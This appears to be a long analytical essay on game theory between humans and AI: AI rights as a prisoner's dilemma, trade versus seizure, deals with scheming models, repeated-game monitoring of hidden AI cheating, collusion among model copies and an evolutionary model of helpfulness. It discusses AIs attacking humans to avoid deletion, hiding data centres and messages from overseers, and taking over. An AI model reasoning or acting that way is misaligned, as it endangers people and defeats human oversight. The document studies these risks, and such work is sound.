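| **Humans ignore the AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. The threat of legal punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first brings a large advantage and that a war would destroy two thirds of the 6,000 units that peace would produce. They accept that other games might fit better, including the stag hunt, which Goldstein uses to model limited war. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table is therefore better evidence of what rights could achieve in a bad case than of how likely that case is.

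In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) had already linked the prisoner's dilemma to this danger. He argues that writers on AI risk worry about systems that carry out their instructions in harmful ways, but neglect the possibility that an AI might attack humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. If each side is vulnerable to the other, efforts to keep the AI under control could cause the war they are supposed to prevent.

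### A right not to be harmed

The most obvious protection would be a law against needlessly deleting an AI or changing its goals. Its owner could still make it work almost all the time for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans choose whether to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI chooses whether to obey or attack. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the law raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500.

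With these numbers the law works. The AI obeys because 1,500 is more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans exploit it because 3,500 is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 to humans to begin with, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience better than war for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but the AI would gain by attacking, so no version of the law would keep the peace.

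Even where the payoffs favor peace, everything the AI gains comes from humans. The more generous the law, the more tempted humans are to repeal it, and an AI that expects repeal has reason to fight before that happens. Oddly, treating the AI kindly is also dangerous, because if people stopped exploiting it, it could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking them.

### From one large promise to many small ones

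No court could enforce a contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court, and perhaps nobody to bring a case. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use as it liked.

Salib and Goldstein give such a sale its own payoffs. Each side gets 1 if nothing changes hands and 3 if both keep their word. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so neither side risks the deal. A court changes this by making whoever cheats pay compensation. Each side then ends up with 2 after legal costs, less than the 3 from an honest sale.

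A single sale is still worth far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends all trade, while sales can continue. Each side's total from honest sales passes 5,000 at the 1,667th sale, when it reaches 5,001. If both sides expect at least that many sales, neither gains by attacking a partner that would have gone on trading.

Trust also matters, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which gives it 1,000 instead of 0. If the two sides expect n sales, and q is the chance that the other side will keep trading, then trading is worth 3nq and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). With 1,667 sales, trading is better only if q is above 99.9%. With 10,000 sales, q need only be above about 4%, so a long future of trade makes peace possible even between parties that barely trust each other.

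This result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out discounting, the lower weight that people give to later gains, and write that including it would generally only mean more sales. But if each sale is worth 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed. To exceed 5,000, each sale must be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. With one sale a day, a side could value next year's trade at about 80% of this year's and still prefer peace, but with one sale a year it would need almost perfect patience. A small risk that trade will collapse has the same effect as impatience, so a 0.1% chance of collapse before each sale is also enough to make attack more attractive.

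The model also fixes the attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned. An AI that could keep its earnings might trade 1,667 times, then attack, and finish with about 10,000. Past trade therefore doesn't deter an attack, and peace requires that future trade always be worth more than attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace also requires that the two sides not know which sale will be the last. If they knew, each would plan to attack at that sale, then one sale earlier to strike first, and so on back to the start.

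There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of trade between countries counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and in all these cases each side still needed things that the other could supply.

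### Which rights, and when they raise the risk

A right to make contracts is of little use to an AI that cannot keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein add a right to own property. They also add a right to sue for harm, because an owner who may destroy an AI at will can dictate terms to it. They would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because these could upset the balance of power or hide a shift in it. They take no firm position on votes for AIs, but note that foreign companies can rely on their contracts in many countries where they cannot vote.

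Rights also make punishment possible. A court can fine an AI that has money or bar it from a line of business, and can fit the penalty to the offence.

The danger is that owning property would help an AI become stronger. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make things worse if the AI started with moderate power, able to do great harm but with a lot to lose in a war, and used its income to buy computing power, weapons or influence. Eventually it would become so strong that it would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade with humans. Humans would then face a war they could not win, when they might have won an earlier one.

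They still expect rights to reduce the overall risk, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose humans would lose half of all wars against a moderately powerful AI and every war against an overwhelming one, and that granting rights carries a 40% chance of producing an overwhelming AI that attacks. If war is certain without rights, humans face a 50% chance of defeat, and granting rights lowers it to 40%. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, the chance of defeat is 10%, and granting rights raises it to 40%.

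Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems could have to report how they use their computers, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped the AI to escape control, since the offence might not have harmed anyone yet. This is sensible, but it works only while the courts can enforce the penalties. They also propose granting rights early, to systems too weak to be dangerous. Humans could exploit such systems instead, so treating them as trading partners would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

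### An AI that can trade or steal

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a system much stronger than these, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The AI buys if humans can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Otherwise the threat of punishment isn't credible, and the AI steals.

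Next he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If it takes everything, people may move their zinc production to a rival AI's territory or, if they cannot leave, produce less. Taking all the zinc today then reduces what the AI can take later. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, T what it can take in every period without driving people away or discouraging them from working, and δ the weight it gives to the next period. The AI limits itself to T if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

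If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, regular takings are worth at least as much to the AI as taking everything at once only if it weights the next period at about 0.67 or more. At a weight of 0.9, regular takings are worth 400 in total, while taking everything at once is worth 190. Thompson calls these takings skimming where people can leave and taxation where they cannot. The AI pays for nothing in either case, so the relationship is closer to a protection racket than to trade.

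In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. If zinc is worth 40 to the AI and it could get 30 by leaving humans alone, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at 75% or more of immediate delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects the AI to be patient because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan.

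That conclusion is too hopeful because it assumes that the AI needs what people produce. If the AI's own machines could extract 50 units per period from the mines it had seized, s would be 50, more than the 40 it could take in tax, and no amount of patience on the AI's part would protect people. The bleakest case also leaves out forced labour. Thompson discusses slavery only as a version of rule by a single AI, and argues that a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. People could survive on those terms but permanently lose control of their future.

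### What comparative advantage does and does not prove

Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI would still want human work. A side has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other things to do it than the other side would. In the following example, a person and an AI machine can each repair computers or grow crops, which people eat and the AI burns as fuel.

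| | Repairs per hour | Units of crops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 1 | 1 |
| **AI machine** | 10 | 100 |

The AI is better than the person at both growing crops and making repairs. But the AI gives up 10 units of crops for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only 1. Suppose the AI gives the person 5 units per repair. In an eight-hour day, the person makes eight repairs and receives 40 units instead of growing 8. The AI hands over those 40 units but has time to grow 80 more. Compared with not trading, the person gains 32 units and the AI gains 40.

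The theorem compares trade only with being left alone, but the AI might also take the person's land. Suppose the land would bring it 100 units a day, and it would lose 30 a day to damage from the fight, spread over the following years. Seizing the land would then bring it 70 units a day, compared with 40 from trade. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations, and over the same period they took most of the land.

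The theorem also does not guarantee a living wage. If the AI improves its machine to make 200 repairs an hour, it gives up only half a unit of crops for each repair it makes itself. It will not give a person more than that for a repair, so eight repairs earn the person at most 4 units. Someone with land can go back to farming and grow 8, but someone who has sold their land or can no longer afford the rent has at most 4. If they need 5 units a day to survive, they will starve, even though each trade leaves them better off than not trading.

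Whether an AI has more reason to trade with people or to take from them therefore depends heavily on what it is short of. People do not need advanced computer chips to live, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so an AI short of chips has reason to hire people and save its chips for work it values more, however clever it becomes. An AI short of energy has reason to take the power supply for itself, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might solve its energy shortage with fusion reactors, but it might equally build more chip factories, which would give it less reason to hire anyone.

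People might still have some things to sell. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work, and speculate that AI systems trained on human writing may prefer some work to come from humans. People also own land and minerals, but these give the AI a reason to trade only until it has bought them.

Humans could also make seizure less attractive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, much as retreating armies have burned crops to keep them from the enemy. The loss would harm the AI more than it would harm people. If the system raised the AI's losses in the example from 30 to 70 units a day, seizure would be worth 30 and trade would again be better for the AI. Like the price lists for cities and computers, the system would have to be safe from accidents as well as from the AI.

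Stable law also benefits the powerful. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power so that their subjects would invest more. Salib and Goldstein give the opposite example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to those it imprisoned and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. AI systems that relied on courts for their dealings with one another might likewise hesitate to rob humans. Yet the Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade, and AI systems might keep their own property secure while denying humans the same protection.

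### Promises to AI systems

No AI system yet has such rights, but a company could still offer a deal to one of its own systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering money or computing power to a system that is secretly working against its developers if it agrees to do its job in good faith or turn itself in. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such systems could help humans stop more dangerous ones later.

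The main obstacle is that the AI has little reason to believe the offer. If it sees a 25% chance that the company will deliver, a promise of 100 hours of computing time is worth 25 guaranteed hours to it. To match 40 guaranteed hours, the company would have to promise 160. Redwood Research accepts that humans would need to offer more generous terms to make up for such doubts.

An AI would also find it difficult to check the offer. *Being honest with AIs*, another essay from Redwood Research, points out that humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers. An AI that reads about a fund in its name cannot easily tell whether the fund exists or the developers invented it for a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes rules meant to let AI models trust a company's honest offers. Such a policy is believable only if the company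 follows it even when lying would be useful, and safety tests often depend on deceiving the AI.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals with a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. The AI would be safe and useful during the term, and humans would pay it later, after checking that it had complied and would spend the payment acceptably. This protects humans but requires the AI to trust them for years. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, an AI could receive an hour of computing time as soon as it exposed a flaw in its own training, so it would not have to trust that future managers would keep the deal.

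The opposite worry is that the AI would break its word. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a young AI that offers humans a share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. It advises humans to refuse, partly because such an AI probably would not value keeping promises for their own sake. That is a good reason to reject this bargain, in which a huge shift in power creates a commitment problem. It is less of a reason to reject small deals with an AI that stays weak, because humans can check its work before giving anything in return.

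A company's promise to an AI is believable only if the AI can check it and someone other than the company can enforce it. An independent trustee could hold the payment from the start, and a court could hear complaints brought on the AI's behalf. A public record of kept promises would also help if the AI had reason to think the record was genuine.

### Scenario: trade under law

In a scenario of trade under law, AI systems own property and make contracts, and most disputes go to court. Suppose 200 AI systems have bank accounts and rent their own data centres. One of them designs antibiotics and spends the income searching for prime numbers, though no human customer wants them. It employs 3,000 human technicians because it is short of chips and would rather not use any to run repair robots.

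The cooling plant at the AI's largest site dries up the wells of a nearby town. The town sues, and after eighteen months the court orders the AI to pay for a new water supply. It pays because it would otherwise lose its licence to rent chips. The next year it wins a case against a hospital group that used its drug designs without paying. Another system sells forged medical records for two years before an auditor notices. By then forty patients have died after receiving the wrong treatment. The court confiscates the system's savings and bars it from medical work.

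Some of the harm is legal, so the people harmed have no one to sue. AI systems outbid farmers for land near power stations, rents in those districts double, and thousands of families move away. According to the labour ministry, AI systems' annual spending on human work has fallen in seven of the past ten years.

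## How conflict can recur inside lasting cooperation

Courts can settle a dispute between people and an AI only if they can establish what happened, and the evidence of a breach is sometimes ambiguous. Suppose an alliance of AI systems has promised to limit its computing power, and its electricity use rises. The alliance may be training a forbidden system or cooling its machines through a hot summer. Governments that ignore such signs invite cheating, but responding to them will sometimes mean punishing an AI that has kept its word. Fights can therefore recur regularly even in a stable and worthwhile peace.

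Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. As in a long series of sales, a side may hold back because of what it would lose later, here through retaliation. The threat of retaliation can be enough if each side sees exactly what the other does, but if they see only rough signs, they have to retaliate from time to time.

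### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for cartels, groups of firms that hold back production to keep prices high. Each firm could earn more by secretly selling more. The other firms cannot see its sales, only the market price, and a low price may mean either that someone cheated or that customers bought less. The firms therefore follow a rule that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they all raise production for a fixed period and then return to the cartel's terms.

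If the rule works, no firm has a reason to cheat, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to go through with the price war, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed that nobody had cheated, a firm could cheat without being punished.

Green and Porter wrote about firms, so applying their model to humans and AI is an inference. The model fits limited breaches best, such as a hidden data centre, because a successful takeover would leave humans unable to retaliate in the next round.

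### A worked example

Suppose humans and an AI renew their cooperation every year. A peaceful year is worth 3 to each side and a year of conflict is worth 1. A side that secretly cheats gets 4 that year. False alarms occur in 5% of peaceful years, and cheating raises the chance of an alarm to 80%. Each alarm brings four years of conflict, and then peace resumes.

If neither side cheats, an alarm comes once every 20 peaceful years on average. The two sides then spend 4 of every 24 years, or one year in six, in conflict. Their average payoff is still about 2.67 a year, far more than the 1 they would get from permanent conflict.

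Whether cheating pays depends partly on the discount factor, the weight that a side gives to next year relative to this year. Let it be 0.95. Let V be the total value of the relationship at the start of a peaceful year, and W its value when a conflict is about to begin:

V = 3 + 0.95 × (0.95V + 0.05W)

W = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴V

In the equation for V, the 0.95 before the brackets is the discount factor, and the 0.95 inside them is the chance of a year without an alarm. The solution is V ≈ 54.0 and W ≈ 47.7, so each conflict reduces the value of the relationship by about 6.3. Cheating raises the chance of a conflict starting a year later by 75 percentage points, so the expected discounted loss is 0.95 × 0.75 × 6.3, or about 4.5. The immediate gain from cheating is only 1, so both sides keep to the agreement.

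The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain from cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Cheating raises the chance of an alarm to only 20% | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| False alarms occur in half of peaceful years | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| The discount factor is 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Cheating pays 8 instead of 4 | 5 | 4.5 | No |
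| A year of conflict is worth 2.6 to the side that cheats | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Conflict lasts one year instead of four | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |

Progress in AI could cause several of the changes that break cooperation. An AI that gets better at hiding its activities is less likely to set off an alarm. One that no longer needs anything from people loses little in a conflict, and one that can seize more at once gains more by cheating.

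The discount factor also depends on how likely the relationship is to continue. If an AI has a 60% chance of being retired each year, it has reason to give next year a weight of at most 0.4, unless it cares about its successors. Replacing AI systems frequently could therefore weaken the threat of retaliation.

Longer conflicts deter cheating more strongly. Five years of conflict after each alarm would raise the expected loss to 5.3, enough to deter cheating that gains 8, but the two sides would then spend a fifth of their time in conflict. Endless conflict would raise the expected loss to 14.6, but the first false alarm would then end the peace for good, after about 20 years on average.

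The last row suggests that four-year conflicts are longer than necessary in the original example. One year of conflict per alarm would still deter cheating and would reduce the time in conflict from 17% to 5%. But one-year conflicts sustain cooperation only if cheating raises the chance of an alarm to at least about 60%, compared with 22% for four-year conflicts. Short conflicts are therefore risky when it is hard to measure how well an AI can hide its cheating.

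### When to punish, and when to forgive

The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), thinks that mild penalties on weak evidence usually do worse than harsh penalties on strong evidence. His reason is that weak evidence doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad very well, so reacting to it more often wastes much of the value of cooperation, even if each reaction is milder.

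In the example, suppose inspectors act only on strong evidence, which appears in 1% of honest years and 40% of years with cheating, and each alarm leads to four years of conflict. The two sides then spend about 4% of their time in conflict. If the inspectors instead act on weak evidence, which appears in 20% of honest years and 90% of years with cheating, and each alarm leads to only one year of conflict, the two sides spend 17% of their time in conflict. Both policies deter cheating, but acting only on strong evidence leads to much less conflict.

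This argument needs amending for humans and AI because harsh penalties between them, unlike a price war, might escalate into a catastrophe. Cutting off an AI's electricity for four years, for example, could make it desperate enough to attack. So a harsh penalty is better than a mild one only if both sides can still control it.

Both sides are also tempted to skip the penalty. When an alarm sounds in the example, both can infer that nobody cheated, and each would gain about 6.3 if they forgave it. But if they always forgave, cheating would go unpunished. They can safely forgive when they find an explanation that a cheater could not have faked, such as a fault in a meter that only a neutral inspector can open. They could also forgive some alarms at random, as long as they acted on enough of them to deter cheating. Acting on half would be enough, and would reduce the time in conflict to 9%.

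### Feared retaliation and policing one's own side

Humans and AI would each be a large population, and most disputes would begin between individuals. In 1996, Fearon and his fellow political scientist David Laitin described two ways ethnic groups keep such disputes from destroying the peace. In the first, fear of a spiral, people take care not to start a quarrel because they expect it to draw in both groups quickly. In the second, in-group policing, people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the offender.

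Fear of retaliation is a poor way to keep the peace in a large population if offences sometimes happen anyway. If each AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously harming someone, through a fault or on purpose, the chance of at least one offence in a year is about 10% with 1,000 systems and almost 100% with 100,000. If every offence set humans and AI systems against each other, the two populations would be fighting nearly all the time in the larger case. Under in-group policing, the offender's own group punishes only the offender, so the two populations don't have to fight over each offence.

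Fearon and Laitin studied people, so extending their idea to AI is again an inference. In-group policing among AI systems would require lasting identities, a way to identify which system did wrong, and an authority with the power to punish it.

AI agents do not have lasting identities by default. Hammond and colleagues point out that operators can easily create and destroy agents and run them from a distance, which gives others little reason to trust the agents. They suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it could build a reputation, as sellers do in online marketplaces. An operator might still put a different model behind a trusted identifier. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove which model did a piece of work, but they would also need to protect users' privacy.

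To find the offender, investigators would need records of what each agent did. Other AI systems may understand those records better than people can, much as villagers may know which of their neighbours started a fight. Hammond and colleagues note that models derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. This could help them identify an offender, but it could also help them collude with it.

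The body that punishes could be a developer, an association of AI systems or a court with both human and AI judges. It would need control over something the offender values, such as money or computer chips, and a reason to use that control even when the offence benefited its own side. For example, a developer whose AI stole a rival's designs might prefer to keep them. The threat of losing all trade with outsiders could give the developer a reason to punish the AI, so in-group policing may still depend on some fear of wider retaliation.

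An organisation strong enough to discipline every AI system could also lead them all into a war. Building AIs on many different designs, as Goldstein proposes, would make such an alliance harder to form, but would also make it harder for AIs to police one another.

### When the offender has ten thousand copies

An offender in an ethnic group is one person with their own character, but an AI offender might be one of 10,000 copies of the same trained network. If it stole because of a flaw in that network, deleting it would leave the flaw in all the others. The threat of deletion might not deter theft either, because a copy that cares about its goal but not its own survival can expect the other 9,999 to keep pursuing that goal.

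Humans could instead punish the whole family of copies, for example by reducing its supply of chips. That makes sense if the copies share goals and all gain from the offence. But it brings back collective punishment, so a false alarm about one copy would harm thousands of innocent ones and the people who rely on them. The right target may depend on the cause. If one operator's instructions led a copy to steal, the operator should lose its licence, but if a flaw in the shared network caused the theft, humans should withdraw or repair every copy.

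Copies of the same model may also be poor at policing each other. Hammond and colleagues expect that a small number of underlying models may power many AI agents, which would then share the same weaknesses and biases. An AI judge might fail to notice an offence that it would have committed itself, or might help to hide it. In one experiment they describe, researchers told language models to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old and were following instructions, so the results show that secret cooperation is possible but not how often AI police would choose it.

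Similarity between AI copies can make their misconduct easier to detect. If 1,000 copies face the same temptation and all give in, and each has an independent 1% chance of being caught, investigators will almost certainly catch at least one and can then examine the rest. This helps with repeated small offences such as fraud, but it would come too late to stop a single coordinated attack.

Some decision theorists think that similar agents should take their similarity into account when deciding whether to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, an agent might cooperate because it expects that the other will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss how this reasoning could restrain conflict among AI systems. It protects people much less, because an AI has little reason to think that a human government's choice will match its own. AI systems could therefore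 end up trusting one another more than they trust people.

### How AI systems treat one another

The evidence on whether AI systems avoid conflict with one another is mixed. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Research on similar dilemmas has found that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the collapse. This retaliation has no agreed end, unlike the four-year conflicts in the example.

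Behavior also varied widely between models. In an experiment that passed successful strategies from one generation of agents to the next, groups of Claude models cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. In a separate simulation with eight imaginary countries, all five language models tested showed some form of escalation. These results all date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but they suggest that intelligence alone does not make a model peaceful.

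Cooperation between AI systems can also harm people. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with only two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their prices to collude. If so, the algorithms formed the kind of self-policing cartel that Green and Porter described, at drivers' expense.

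More capable systems might bargain with one another by making commitments that humans cannot match. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that divide a resource. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a program that sets what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

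Conflict follows if Alice and Bob lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob. Each might see a reason to commit early so that the other has to adapt. Alice could refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, since Bob gains nothing from a commitment that cannot influence her. But Bob might do the same, and then both could commit without knowing that their demands clash.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither AI has private information. Fearon explains war by private information and commitments that nobody can trust, so DiGiovanni's model shows that conflict might still occur without either problem. The model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal when conflicts recur. An AI that expects many disputes might fight over a small one to gain a reputation for firmness. Hammond and colleagues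 think such a reputation would often be hard to build, because the AI must bear the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment for them.

Commitments could make retaliation more predictable, since each side would know exactly when it starts and ends. They could also turn a four-year conflict into a permanent one if a program had no way to stop. DiGiovanni mentions separating an AI's demands from a rule for renegotiating them. The rule would take effect only if the demands clashed, and would replace a fight with something less destructive. It would have to avoid rewarding excessive demands. If Alice and Bob shrank their claims in proportion, for example, Bob could get more by asking for 90%.

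### How a small risk adds up

The main objection to a future of recurring conflict is that any one conflict might become a catastrophe. If each has a 1% chance of doing so and one occurs every 24 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is 0.99 to the power n/24. That is about 66% over 1,000 years and under 2% over 10,000 years. An arrangement that looks stable for a human lifetime may therefore be almost certain to fail in the long run.

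But the risk need not stay at 1%. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the risk falls in different ways.

| Risk per conflict | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 66% | 1.5% |
| Halves after each conflict | 98% | 98% |
| Halves after each conflict, but never falls below 0.1% | 95% | 65% |
| 1% in the first conflict, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 96% | 94% |

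The risk can fall slowly, but it has to keep falling. A slow decline with no lower limit leaves far less cumulative risk over 10,000 years than a rapid decline that stops at 0.1%. Accidents that practice cannot prevent would therefore matter more than how fast people learn.

The calculation also assumes that 1% is the true risk of every conflict. It might instead be an average that reflects ignorance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that conflicts between humans and AI never become catastrophes, and a 50% chance that each has a 2% risk of becoming one. The first conflict still has a 1% risk on average, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 years is about 50% instead of 1.5%. People would find it hard to learn which of these worlds they lived in. Ten conflicts would take 240 years, and if none became a catastrophe, the probability of the dangerous world would fall only from 50% to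 45%.

### What could lower the risk

Better evidence would make conflicts rarer. If false alarms fell from 5% to 1% of peaceful years, a four-year conflict would come once every 104 years on average. At a constant 1% risk of catastrophe per conflict, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to 91% over 1,000 years but would be only 38% over 10,000. Rarer conflicts would therefore delay catastrophe, but lasting safety depends on making each conflict less dangerous.

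Automatic pauses could give people time to find out what is happening. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, though they did not start it, and a temporary halt to trading was part of the response. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar rules that would require AI systems to stop interacting, or return to earlier strategies, if their behaviour passed certain limits. In a conflict with AI, both sides would have to obey the pause, and neither would do so if it expected the other to use the time to prepare an attack.

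Human control over the most destructive weapons would help prevent an error from spreading. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear response even if its leaders were dead. This made the threat of retaliation more believable, but would have left little chance to correct a mistake. Human control does not guarantee that mistakes will be caught, however. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override the system but relied on its assessment.

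Using many different AI models would make it less likely that one flaw disables every hospital or turns every system hostile at once. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined, suggests that a conflict with one AI could quickly become a conflict with many. Developers could also train AI systems to punish in measured ways. Hammond and colleagues observe that cooperation often requires a willingness to punish cheats, but that vengefulness is a crude way to produce that willingness.

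These measures might not lower the risk if AI power grew faster than people learned to contain it. After a crisis, both humans and the AI would know more about where human defences had failed. The halving in the table is an assumption that is most plausible if the balance of power stays roughly steady between conflicts.

### Scenario: recurring crises

In a scenario of recurring crises, limited periods of retaliation interrupt cooperation, which then resumes. Suppose a network of AI systems manages irrigation and freight on three continents in return for a fixed quota of electricity. Satellites look for heat from hidden data centres. If nobody can explain a suspicious heat source within sixty days, four years of sanctions begin under a treaty. Governments cut the quota by a third, and the network stops managing their freight and irrigation.

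After nineteen quiet years, a satellite detects heat under a mountain range. The sanctions begin, food prices rise by 40%, and about 9,000 people die over the next two years, mostly because medicines arrive late. In the third year, geologists trace the heat to a volcanic vent. Both sides ask the treaty court to lift the sanctions early. It refuses, because a network that wanted to hide a data centre could build one beside a vent. The governments restore the quota on the agreed date, and freight resumes within a week.

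A person who lives to ninety can expect to see three or four such periods. During the next one, an automated system misses the end date and keeps the water pumps off in a city of two million. Engineers need 31 hours to reach the building and cut its power. Under the revised treaty, sanctions lapse at midnight unless an official from each side signs a one-day extension.

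## Whether dependence on humans keeps AI cooperative

A recurring crisis ends because each side still needs something from the other. Butler thought that the machines' need for people would also make the machines kind. Lo and Zhao examine that idea with an evolutionary model in a November 2026 draft that has not been peer-reviewed. In their model, helpfulness spreads among AI systems that need people only if people favour the systems that helped them, and even then there may be too little of it for humanity to survive.

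### Helpfulness as insurance

The model treats AI systems as populations that reproduce. A lineage is a family of AI copies that share the same trained network and often the same data centres. Companies run more copies of whatever earns money and train the next version from it, so some lineages grow faster than others. The model tracks only which behaviour becomes common, and the copies in it do not plan or reason about people.

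In each training cycle, a helpful copy uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed copy uses everything to make more copies. Helpful copies therefore multiply more slowly in normal times. Their work may make humanity richer and better able to supply chips and electricity, but this gives them no advantage over their competitors, because every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing for people.

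AIs that help people gain an advantage when systems fail. One software fault, power loss or forced shutdown can disable every copy in a lineage at once, and many then need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the copies that helped, helping brings a small loss in most cycles but a large gain when such a failure occurs.

Suppose helping takes 5% of a copy's resources and a shared failure happens once in 50 cycles. People restore 98% of helpful copies and 2% of self-directed ones, and no copy can restore itself. The table follows three lineages through 49 normal cycles and one failure. Sizes are multiples of what a wholly self-directed lineage would reach in the normal cycles alone.

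| Copies that help | Size after 49 normal cycles | Share that survives the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 38% | 0.39 | 38% | 0.15 |
| All | 0.08 | 98% | 0.08 |

The mixed lineage ends up more than seven times as large as the self-directed one and almost twice as large as the wholly helpful one. Because growth compounds, a lineage loses more from one near-extinction than it gains from many good cycles.

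### How much helpfulness natural selection favours

The model uses these quantities:

- p is the chance of a shared failure in one AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts from three months to a year.
- c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is the accuracy of human restoration. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.
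- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- hH is human restoration capacity, the number of copies in the next generation that people provide for each copy they restore.
- hA is the AI's own restoration capacity, the number of copies in the next generation that each copy leaves after a failure without human help.
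- m is the number of copies that a self-directed copy produces in a normal cycle.

Let f be the share of a lineage's copies that help. A failure multiplies the size of the lineage by (1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH, and a normal cycle multiplies it by m(1 − cf). Over many cycles, the lineage that grows fastest is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

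Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share that natural selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

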